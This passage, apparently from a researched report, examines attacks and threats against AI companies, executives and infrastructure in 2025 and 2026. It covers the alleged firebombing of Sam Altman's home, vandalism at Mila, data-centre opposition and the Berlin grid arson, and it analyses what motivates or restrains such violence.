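No attack followed that day, but the man disappeared and was still missing weeks later. Police announced no charges over the alleged threat at the time, and the evidence of his intentions consists mainly of statements by OpenAI, his former colleagues and callers to the police. Stop AI had an obvious reason to distance itself from him, but its members also knew him best, and reporting their own founder was bound to embarrass them.

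### The firebomb at Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, came from Spring, a suburb of Houston. According to his lawyer, he attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that PauseAI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI described one as "ambiguous". The group said he had no role in it.

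Prosecutor Heather Trevisan told a judge that Moreno-Gama spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and find Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman a few days before the attack. If Trevisan is right, the article came too late to have given him the idea.

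He checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, summarised records of the next few days that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. On April 8 a young woman phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, about 200 miles north, and returned to the San Francisco hotel on April 9. The authorities have not explained the trip. In June police were still trying to identify the woman because they thought she might have helped him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or new acquaintance could have made it without knowing of any plan.

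Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama reached Altman's house in the Russian Hill district at about 3:30 a.m. on April 10. Security cameras recorded someone in a dark hooded top throwing a Molotov cocktail. It landed on top of the metal driveway gate and started a small fire, and the thrower ran away.

Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

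The document, titled "Your Last Warning", named him as its author. In it he allegedly argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. He wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. If he wrote it, the document and his arrest at OpenAI's door make this one of the clearer cases of an attacker's identity and stated motive. The remaining dispute is mostly about his intent and state of mind.

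Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. The attack drew a lot of attention to the subject, but there is no sign that it slowed OpenAI's work.

### The charges and the defence

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged Moreno-Gama with 11 offences, according to her office's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Eight concern Altman's house: two counts of attempted murder, one of arson, one of attempted arson and four of possessing or igniting a firebomb. The other three concern OpenAI's headquarters and include attempted arson of an occupied building. One attempted murder count is for Altman and the other for a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*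 (2026).

Federal prosecutors brought two more charges: attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge does not have to involve a gun, because federal law classes a firebomb as a firearm that its owner must register. His state of mind matters most in the state case, because attempted murder requires proof that he meant to kill someone and neither federal charge does.

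US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. The parts of the document that prosecutors have described are about executives and investors. Someone could attack them to stop AI without trying to influence the government, so a plainly ideological attack can fail to meet Missakian's condition.

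Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said prosecutors were turning a vandalism case into one that could bring a life sentence and wanted a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary member of the public. Trevisan called that suggestion offensive and said it was luck that nobody died. She told the court that Moreno-Gama wanted to kill the people in the house, or drive them out and kill them as they left.

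The public evidence for an ambush outside the house is weak. Jenkins alleges that the defendant brought a gun from Texas, but the federal list of what police found on him includes no gun. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found one in a hotel room registered to him. If it was his only gun, he left it behind when he went to Altman's house. The evidence that he meant to kill by fire is stronger. He allegedly threw the bomb at an hour when the household would be asleep, and wrote that he had tried to kill Altman. The fire was small, which helps the defence argue that this was vandalism, but he may have intended to kill and failed through lack of skill.

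Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Later that month, Ward asked the court to release him or set bail at $10,000, arguing that he had strong family support and was not dangerous. Judge Kenneth Wine refused. He said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently", and that he had to protect the public. The court has also ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released.

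On July 8 a judge set August 19, 2026 as the date for the preliminary hearing, where the court decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead that day, since the court had already postponed it at the defendant's request. The charges remain unproven.

### Illness and belief

The lawyers have disagreed about Moreno-Gama's mental health from the start. In April Ward said that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute crisis. Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that he had understood what he saw as his mission, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. (Autism is not a mental illness, and nothing made public suggests that it led to the attack.)

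Jenkins's position has since become harder to defend. Ward told the court in May that the defendant had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, before there was a criminal case against him, and had received more than one diagnosis. Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill. In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco. In California, diversion allows a judge to pause a prosecution while a defendant gets treatment, and to dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. Maxwell had reported in June that the defendant's lawyers were seeking diversion, but Ward said in July that they were not pursuing it for now.

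The claim that he was psychotic at the time of the attack is narrower, and so far it comes from his lawyers. Trevisan complained that they had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that she had supplied what she intended to use and did not have to supply more until 30 days before a trial. Prosecutors have therefore had little chance to test the claim.

A person with delusions can still rent a car and book a hotel, so evidence of planning doesn't rule out psychosis. Prominent AI researchers take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, so fearing it isn't a sign of psychosis either. The change in his behaviour is more informative. Newsday (2026) reported that Ward said he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI. If that is right, he held the belief well before the alleged crisis. The belief would explain why he chose Altman,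 and illness might help explain why he turned to violence when most people with the same fear do not.

Even serious mental illness would not automatically excuse him. California's insanity defence requires a defendant to show that he could not understand what he was doing or could not tell right from wrong.

The Stop AI founder's mental health is even less clear. His former colleagues called his behaviour volatile and erratic, but that doesn't establish its cause, and no diagnosis is public. His case differs in that he belonged to a small group whose members noticed a change and called the police. Moreno-Gama had a family, a church and a psychiatrist, but by Trevisan's account none of them stopped him. Researchers have generally found mental illness to be more common among terrorists who act alone than among members of groups, partly because groups avoid recruits who seem unreliable. But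 most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so a diagnosis alone would be little help in identifying the next attacker.

### The gunfire two days later

At about 1:40 a.m. on April 12, a car stopped near Altman's property and someone fired a shot from the passenger window, according to a San Francisco Standard report relayed by Fox News. Guards heard the shot, and a camera recorded the number plate. Police traced the car to a 25-year-old woman and arrested her and a 23-year-old man at another address in the city. Officers seized three firearms there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026).

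No evidence of an anti-AI motive has become public. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the two suspects had acted deliberately. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) describes them in its headline as targeting the house, but notes that the police statement mentioned neither Altman nor a possible motive. It is also unclear whether a bullet hit the house, because ABC News wrote that gunfire had struck it while police referred to a possible shooting nearby.

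The timing is the main reason to suspect a connection with AI. News organisations had just shown where Altman lived, so an imitator would have known where to go. But anyone with another grievance against a famous and wealthy man would have known too, and the shooting may have had nothing to do with his house. Without a message, an online history or a statement by one of the suspects, it would be wrong to count the shooting as an attack on AI.

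### Broken windows in Montreal

Late on September 15, 2026, about ten people smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti on the walls at the offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Officers on patrol discovered the damage at about 11:45 p.m., according to 华侨网's *人工智慧研究大樓 晚間遭到塗鴉破壞* (2026). Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, but there was no word about charges the next morning, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Investigators interviewed her.

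Wilkins described protesters ransacking a laboratory, which suggests that they got inside and wrecked it. Police described less damage, and people could have done all of it from the street. Police did not estimate the cost in their first statements.

The number of targets is also uncertain. *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported damage to the offices of two AI organisations, one of them Mila. The Montreal police mentioned only one building. Both accounts could be right, since private AI companies have also had offices in Mila's complex.

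The graffiti included a call to "burn the data centers", so hostility to AI is clear, but the reason for it isn't. Wilkins connected the attack with growing fear of an AI doomsday, but someone angry about electricity use, job losses or surveillance could also have written the slogan. Police named no group in the first reports, and the arrested woman's views are not public.

Mila was a strange target for anyone mainly worried about extinction, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic and has called for much stricter control of it. Mila is also an academic research institute, not a data centre. But its offices are on an ordinary city street, and like CLODO and Kaczynski, the attackers may simply have chosen a target they could reach.

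### What four incidents can show

| Incident | Target | Evidence of motive | Harm | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged threat, November 2025 | OpenAI's staff | Accounts from OpenAI and Stop AI | Staff told to stay inside | No charges announced at the time |
| Firebomb and threats, April 10, 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Document against AI, allegedly by the suspect | Small fire on a gate | State and federal charges; not-guilty plea in the state case |
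| Gunfire, April 12, 2026 | Unclear | None made public | No reported injuries | Two arrests |
| Vandalism, September 15, 2026 | Mila, and reportedly a second AI office | Graffiti | Smashed windows and painted walls | One arrest; no word of charges in the first reports |

Only the firebomb and the Montreal vandalism were completed attacks with an explicit message against AI, and two attacks are too few to establish a trend. Even if there had been none the year before, a rise from zero to two could easily be chance. If the risk was the same in both years, each attack was equally likely to fall in either one, so there was a one in four chance that both fell in the second.

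The long-term rate is just as uncertain. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, two in a year are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from one every four years to seven a year. But publicity for one attack may encourage another, which would make the range wider still.

The table almost certainly leaves out many threats. Companies have good reasons not to publicize them, and a threatening letter to a junior researcher would rarely make the news abroad, although even a gunshot of unknown purpose near Altman's house did. Serious violence is harder to miss, so the table is probably more complete for firebombs than for threats or broken windows.

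These cases also cannot provide a profile of the typical attacker. Prosecutors have publicly accused only one person, Moreno-Gama, of violence with a stated anti-AI motive, and other attackers may not share traits such as his age or psychiatric treatment. Counting incidents gives a night of vandalism the same weight as a firebomb thrown at a house where people were sleeping. People might have died if the fire had spread from the gate, but the number of attacks would have been the same.

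## Threats and sabotage against data centres and other AI infrastructure

Many more people now live near a data centre, or a site proposed for one, than near an AI company's head office. Most opponents act lawfully, and in the United States they have stopped or slowed far more construction than any saboteur is known to have. The unlawful acts include threats and gunfire against local officials. The most harmful were two arson attacks on Berlin's electricity supply, which cut off power to tens of thousands of homes.

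### Lawful opposition in the United States

The most quoted figures on opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the project counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by the end of March 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

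Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, describes the project's method, which may have changed since. Researchers collected local news, government filings, petitions, social media posts and official statements. They called a project blocked if authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition. They called it delayed if a lawsuit, longer review, strong opposition or similar obstacle had disrupted its timetable but the developer was still seeking approval. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people involved, because a group could be the local chapter of a national organisation or a few neighbours with a social media page. Some groups mainly opposed power plants.

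A blocked project can also come back. One $14 billion project in Arizona made up nearly four fifths of the total value of the projects that the first report listed as blocked. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024, but three months later announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support.

Projects also wait for permits and grid connections, so opposition is rarely the only cause of a delay, as Data Center Watch itself warns. A developer in Wake County, North Carolina, withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt campus after protests and petitions, but blamed changes to zoning rules. 10a Labs sells the full reports, which are most useful to companies worried about opposition, so it has some interest in the opposition looking large.

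TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives later figures from Data Center Watch, for the second quarter of 2026, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from another firm, Relae.

| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | Type of project | Projects | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
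| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled only | 16 | $64 billion | Not given |

Opposition may not have weakened in the second quarter despite the fall, since the 45 projects equalled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. But the number of groups had almost stopped growing, perhaps because most places with a project already had a group. Relae's total isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out delays. Relae counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later.

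Opponents of data centres mostly work through ordinary local politics. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) counted 17 ballot measures on data centres that advanced during the 2026 election cycle. Some governments now act before anyone has proposed a specific project. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, has suspended data centre development through 2031 to protect its water supply.

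Their reasons are mostly local too, such as electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Someone with these concerns may not oppose AI and may use it every day. The opposition also crosses party lines. In the first report, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a huge data centre project in Utah, has claimed that national groups opposing such projects receive Chinese money, but experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence of Chinese interference.

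Arrests are rare for a movement of this size. Wilkins counted at least 37 at American data-centre protests in 2026 through August 3, or about one for every 22 groups. In 12 other cases, police stepped in to keep people from confronting local leaders. An arrest can come out of a tense meeting and have nothing to do with sabotage. In Hobart, Indiana, for example, a maintenance manager refused to identify himself for the record before speaking at a public meeting about an Amazon data centre. Police began to remove him and, by his account, arrested him for trespass and disorderly conduct when he asked why.

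### Threats and gunfire against local officials

Local officials decide whether most data centre projects go ahead, and a few people have tried to frighten them. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the Indianapolis home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt. The grievance is much clearer than in the shooting near Sam Altman's home the same month, which has no known motive, but the attacker may have objected only to a large building in the neighbourhood rather than to AI.

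Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) is a weaker source, a technology-site article that cites a Chinese social media post. It describes a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a large project, and a city in Kansas that received so many death threats that it moved public comments online, just after police had arrested a teacher for clapping at a hearing. The article names neither place and mentions no charges over the threats, so these details need better confirmation. Its summary refers to shootings, but the article describes only the one near Altman's home.

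If the Kansas account is right, the threats also harmed lawful opponents, who lost the chance to speak to their representatives in person.

Unnamed experts cited by Gizchina think that angry people target local officials because technology executives have better protection. Officials are easier to reach, since their addresses are often public and few have guards. But residents would have reason to be angry with officials who approved a project regardless of how well its owners were protected. Threats are a poor measure of how many people are prepared to attack, because sending one takes little effort.

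### Acid balloons in Amsterdam

In July 2026 activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons containing acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam. The group said the liquid would damage concrete and steel. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* that the liquid's actual effect was unknown. The protest could not have interrupted any AI service because the data centre was not yet running. It is unclear whether anyone faced charges.

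Extinction Rebellion argued that the project used a loophole to avoid a ban on very large data centres and would consume a huge amount of electricity in an area already short of it. It also objected to the power of a small group of very wealthy people. These complaints would apply equally to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI.

The group claimed the action openly, as in civil disobedience, but it also said it was trying to damage the building, so this was attempted sabotage even if the liquid had no effect. The protest probably worked better as publicity, since it drew international coverage to a local planning dispute.

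### The attacks on Berlin's power supply

In September 2025, an arson attack cut off electricity to about 50,000 households and businesses in south-east Berlin, including the Adlershof technology park. Full supply returned after around 60 hours, according to *45,000 homes in Berlin without power after politically motivated attack* (Issel, 2026). *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million.

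An anonymous letter published online claimed responsibility for the attack on behalf of a group of anarchists. The writers said their target was the technology park, and objected to its links with the arms industry and to work there in fields including AI and robotics. This attack comes closest of the Berlin attacks to an attack on AI, but AI was one of many things the writers objected to, and most of the people who lost power had no part in the work at the park.

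The attack of January 3, 2026, was worse because it came in freezing weather and lasted longer. It cut off power to around 45,000 households, or about 100,000 people, along with more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. Many homes also lost their heating. Engineers reconnected the last households on January 7, according to the city's *Power supply fully restored and stable* (2026). The blackout was Berlin's longest since 1945. Dawn (2026) reported that a relative found an 83-year-old woman alive in her flat during the blackout, but she later died. It is unclear whether the loss of power caused her death.

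Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), a name that far-left cells have used since 2011, claimed responsibility. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) quoted the claim as condemning the "fossil fuel economy" and a "greed for energy". Neither phrase mentions AI, though anyone who objects to greed for energy has an obvious reason to object to data centres. OSW said the group aimed to strike at capitalism and reduce pollution. The group had also claimed an earlier attack on a technology company, the March 2024 sabotage that cut power to a Tesla factory near Berlin.

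Some people suspected that Vulkangruppe was a front for Russia, because the claim of responsibility reportedly read more clearly when translated back into Russian. Germany's interior ministry dismissed this and considered the claim authentic, and the security services thought it unlikely that a foreign state was involved.

Vulkangruppe seems to consist of independent cells with no leader, and by January police had detained nobody over any of its attacks. In March officers searched 17 flats and other premises in Berlin and three other places over the September attack. By July, according to a newspaper report relayed by Mandurino, police were investigating four people aged 28 to 36 for that attack, and federal police had identified suspects in the January one. The four have gone to court to get back the phones and other devices that police seized. If they succeed, prosecutors may be unable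 to use the data on those devices. No one is known to have been convicted of either attack.

A separate series of attacks on the German grid in September 2026 shows how easy it is to misjudge motive. Senior officials in two states at first said they could not rule out a foreign power. Within days the interior minister blamed a single climate activist, and on September 8 police arrested a 48-year-old man who, they said, was carrying explosives. Letters found at several of the sites justified the attacks as part of a fight against fossil fuels, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Everyone relies on the grid, not just AI companies, so an attack on it is not evidence of hostility to AI unless the attacker gives that reason.

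### Burnt Waymo cars

Crowds have burned several driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. These taxis are the most visible AI machines on American streets. On February 10, 2024, people celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car, and someone set it on fire with a firework. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles burned at least five Waymo cars during protests against immigration raids.

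Someone might burn a Waymo car because they hate AI or because they want a dramatic fire during a riot. The cars are easy targets because they stop when people block them and have no driver to protest or get hurt. In Los Angeles, people painted slogans against the immigration agency ICE on Waymo cars before the cars burned. Some protesters may also have objected to surveillance by the cars' cameras, since police can ask Waymo for recordings, but an ordinary car with the same cameras could provoke that objection too.

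The San Francisco case is harder to judge because no political protest was under way. Many residents were angry about driverless cars, and four months earlier a car run by another company, Cruise, had dragged a pedestrian along a city street. But nobody published their reasons for setting the fire, and the presence of a rowdy crowd with fireworks is enough to explain it.

Without a message or a confession, the best evidence of an anti-AI motive would be that a crowd passed ordinary parked cars and burned only driverless ones. Incident counts depend on the standard of evidence. A database that classified incidents by target would record at least five anti-AI arsons in Los Angeles in June 2025, while one that required a stated motive would record none.

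### Why neighbours suffer more than data centres

People who attack a power supply to stop a company mostly hurt its neighbours, because homes, shops and care homes draw electricity from the same public grid. Most homes have no backup, but a large data centre usually has batteries that take over at once and generators that can run for as long as fuel is delivered, so it may keep working while its neighbours have no power. In Berlin in January, even the authorities had too few generators, and OSW noted reports of difficulties in moving patients.

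A company with spare capacity at other sites can also send users' requests there. A training run is harder to move, but developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one. Suppose a run takes 90 days and the developer saves a copy every hour. A 60-hour blackout, like the one in September 2025, would leave households without light or a working fridge, but it would delay the run by at most 61 hours, or less than 3%, even if the site had no backup power.

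These protections are imperfect, because generators can fail to start and computing capacity is scarce enough that moving work to another site may slow the service for everyone. Serious damage inside a data centre would take longer to fix than a power cut, but no ideologically motivated attacker is known to have caused such damage at an AI company's site.

The imbalance may grow, because some developers now plan to generate their own electricity, according to TechSpot. An attack on the public grid would then affect them even less, but would affect everyone nearby just as much as before.

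A data centre is much easier to stop before it is built, when a council can refuse permission and the developer has little to lose by leaving. By Relae's count, American local governments ended 11 projects through formal refusals and zoning bans in the third quarter of 2026, but sabotage isn't known to have ended any.

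## How movements around AI encourage or restrain attacks

The best-known groups that campaign against AI all forbid violence. But the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had joined online forums run by two of them, and the man whose alleged threats kept OpenAI's staff indoors had co-founded one of the groups. Some critics conclude that the groups' warnings drive people to violence, while the groups say they give frightened people something peaceful to do. Both claims are probably partly true, but there are too few cases to measure either effect.

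### The movements and their rules

PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI because it fears a catastrophe. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the same risks. It organises protests, petitions and lobbying, and does not allow its members to break the law.

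Stop AI grew out of a disagreement about that rule. Its two founders had belonged to PauseAI but favoured civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, says "I kicked them out." They launched Stop AI in 2024. One of them later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI counts property damage as violence, according to *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, so its members could block a door but not damage it.

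Other movements have little to do with extinction. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reports that people who live near data centres describe the problems they face online, which leads other communities to oppose projects before construction starts. StopGenAI raises money for people impoverished by generative AI and urges the public to avoid it, according to Futurism. Anti-Tech Revolution wants to dismantle the whole technological system, but only by legal and non-violent means, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

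Some campaigners want AI to advance faster. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* argues that exaggerated fears lead to harmful regulation, just as fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution.

| Movement | Main grievance | Aim | Accepted tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Halt the most advanced AI | Lawful protest and lobbying |
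| Stop AI | The same | End its development | Also civil disobedience, without damage |
| Local data-centre groups | Water, bills, noise | Stop particular projects | Mostly hearings, petitions, lawsuits, ballots |
| Artists and workers | Lost income, training without consent | Payment, consent or less AI | Lawsuits, boycotts; some poison their own pictures |
| Anti-Tech Revolution | Technology as a whole | Dismantle the system | Legal and non-violent |
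| Advocates of open AI | A few companies control AI | Published models | Open releases and letters; a few people leak |
| Advocates of faster AI | Regulation delays benefits | Fewer restrictions | Lobbying and argument |

A movement's aims are a poor guide to its tactics. Anti-Tech Revolution wants far more change than PauseAI does, but both keep to the law. Opponents of a single data centre want much less than either group, yet someone who apparently shared their grievance shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis. The hundreds of local groups opposing data centres have no common leadership that could set a rule on violence or expel anyone for breaking it.

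### What the groups did about the suspects

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the group "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." The group's moderators had once warned the suspect about an ambiguous message, and they banned him after the attack. One of them began deleting his messages, as PauseAI routinely does after a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

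Stop AI said the suspect had joined its forum months earlier and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped taking part. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum and may have denied him an audience. If the charges are true, it did not change his mind, and once he left, the group had no way of knowing what he was planning.

In 2025, members of Stop AI who knew its founder well warned the police and AI companies about him. Such warnings may often be possible. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) found that about 64% of the 119 lone-actor terrorists it studied had told family or friends that they intended to attack. Members of a small group that meets in person are much more likely to notice such signs than thousands of strangers on a public forum.

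PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do." Both have an interest in saying so. The claim is plausible, but nobody can count the people who would have attacked someone if they hadn't joined a peaceful movement.

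### Warnings of extinction

*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures blamed AI's critics for the April attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She said that Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom," but did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

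The Altman case fits this explanation best. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect's alleged document described human extinction, and that he had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. The Stop AI founder belonged to a group with the same fear. But the explanation doesn't fit the Indianapolis shooting or the attacks on Berlin's electricity supply, where the messages concerned data centres, energy and the arms industry.

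The warnings also come from the companies. Abrams quotes Altman's statement to the US Senate that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and Elon Musk's description of AI as a fundamental risk to civilisation. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column about Altman's request for a calmer debate, asked who had made the debate so heated. It is therefore hard to blame campaigners alone for spreading the fear. Abrams wants companies to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", but this is hard to do if an honest estimate of the risk is alarming.

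Abrams cites an earlier example, the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz LaSota. News reports have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. In 2025 prosecutors charged one associate with murdering Curtis Lind, a landlord in California, and another with murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in Vermont. The other dead were two associates and the parents of a third. Abrams writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it, but there is no evidence that anyone killed any of the six for developing AI. Lind had been in a dispute with group members over rent, and Maland died during a traffic stop. Abrams also notes that LaSota does not represent the wider community that discusses the risks of AI.

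### Talk of inevitability and job loss

The experts whom Combs interviewed instead blamed the desperation that comes from hearing that AI will take jobs and that nobody can stop it. *Beyond Misuse*, by the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, develops this explanation more fully. According to Abrams's summary in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026), Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI creates grievances about work, the power of institutions, and personal and social life. These grievances become worse because people can't tell who is responsible for the harm and because the technology changes faster than governments can respond.

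This theory describes conditions, and it predicts widespread anger better than it predicts who will attack. That anger exists. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, though Axios notes that research suggests the number is smaller. Lubrano found online comments sympathising with the person who attacked Altman's home, including "this should be a nightly occurrence."

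None of the known attackers has said that AI took his job. The Altman suspect worked at a pizzeria, and according to accounts of his document, it was about extinction, not wages. Desperation may still have contributed in his case, because someone who thinks extinction is near and governments won't act could feel as trapped as someone who expects to be unemployed.

If this theory is right, the remedy is to give people a real say. Local opponents of data centres often have one, since councils can refuse permission, and nearly all of these opponents have kept to lawful methods. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because most people keep to lawful methods anyway.

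### Personal crisis

Both the Altman suspect and the Stop AI founder had taken up their cause well before they reportedly showed signs of crisis. Their cases don't fit the view that the crisis comes first and the person finds a cause later.

Lubrano also cites reports that, months before the attack, the suspect spoke on a podcast of "Luigi'ing" company chiefs. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. If the reports are right, the suspect had considered violence before the crisis that his lawyers describe, and took the idea from an attack unrelated to AI. The example of Thompson's killing, and not only illness, may therefore help explain why he allegedly turned to violence.

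Much of the sabotage in Europe fits none of the three explanations. In April 2026 an anarchist cell allegedly damaged electrical equipment near Bourges in France and cut power to arms factories. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from the extremism research network GNET, distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy technology from people who add hostility to technology to an older ideology. The anarchists who claimed the Berlin attacks appear to belong to the second group, as they already had a reason to attack infrastructure before AI became another.

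### Why so few people act

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) argue in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that opinion and action are separate, and describe each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid ranks people by how strongly they support a cause, up to those who feel a personal duty to use violence. The action pyramid ranks them by what they do, from nothing through lawful activism to terrorism. Someone near the top of the opinion pyramid may do nothing for the cause. People can also become violent without strong opinions, for example because they want revenge or follow a friend.

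Very few people who fear that AI will cause human extinction appear to turn to violence. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. That is about 90 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Prosecutors have publicly accused one person of violence against the AI industry with this fear as the stated motive. Even if there were 100 more unidentified attackers, they would make up fewer than one in 800,000 of those who share the fear.

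Many of the 90 million probably gave the question little thought, so committed believers would be a much smaller group with a higher rate of attacks. But even if there were only 100,000 of them, the belief alone couldn't identify an attacker, because nearly everyone who holds it is harmless. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which almost 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and very few of those people attacked anyone.

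GNET quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The finding concerns opinions and does not establish that the fear caused the support, since someone who distrusts every institution might well report both.

### What polls can and cannot measure

Polls in 2026 found widespread unease about AI. In an ABC News poll, 57% of Americans, and 65% of those under 30, called AI bad for society. Overall, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, yet half said AI was good for them personally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of people opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July.

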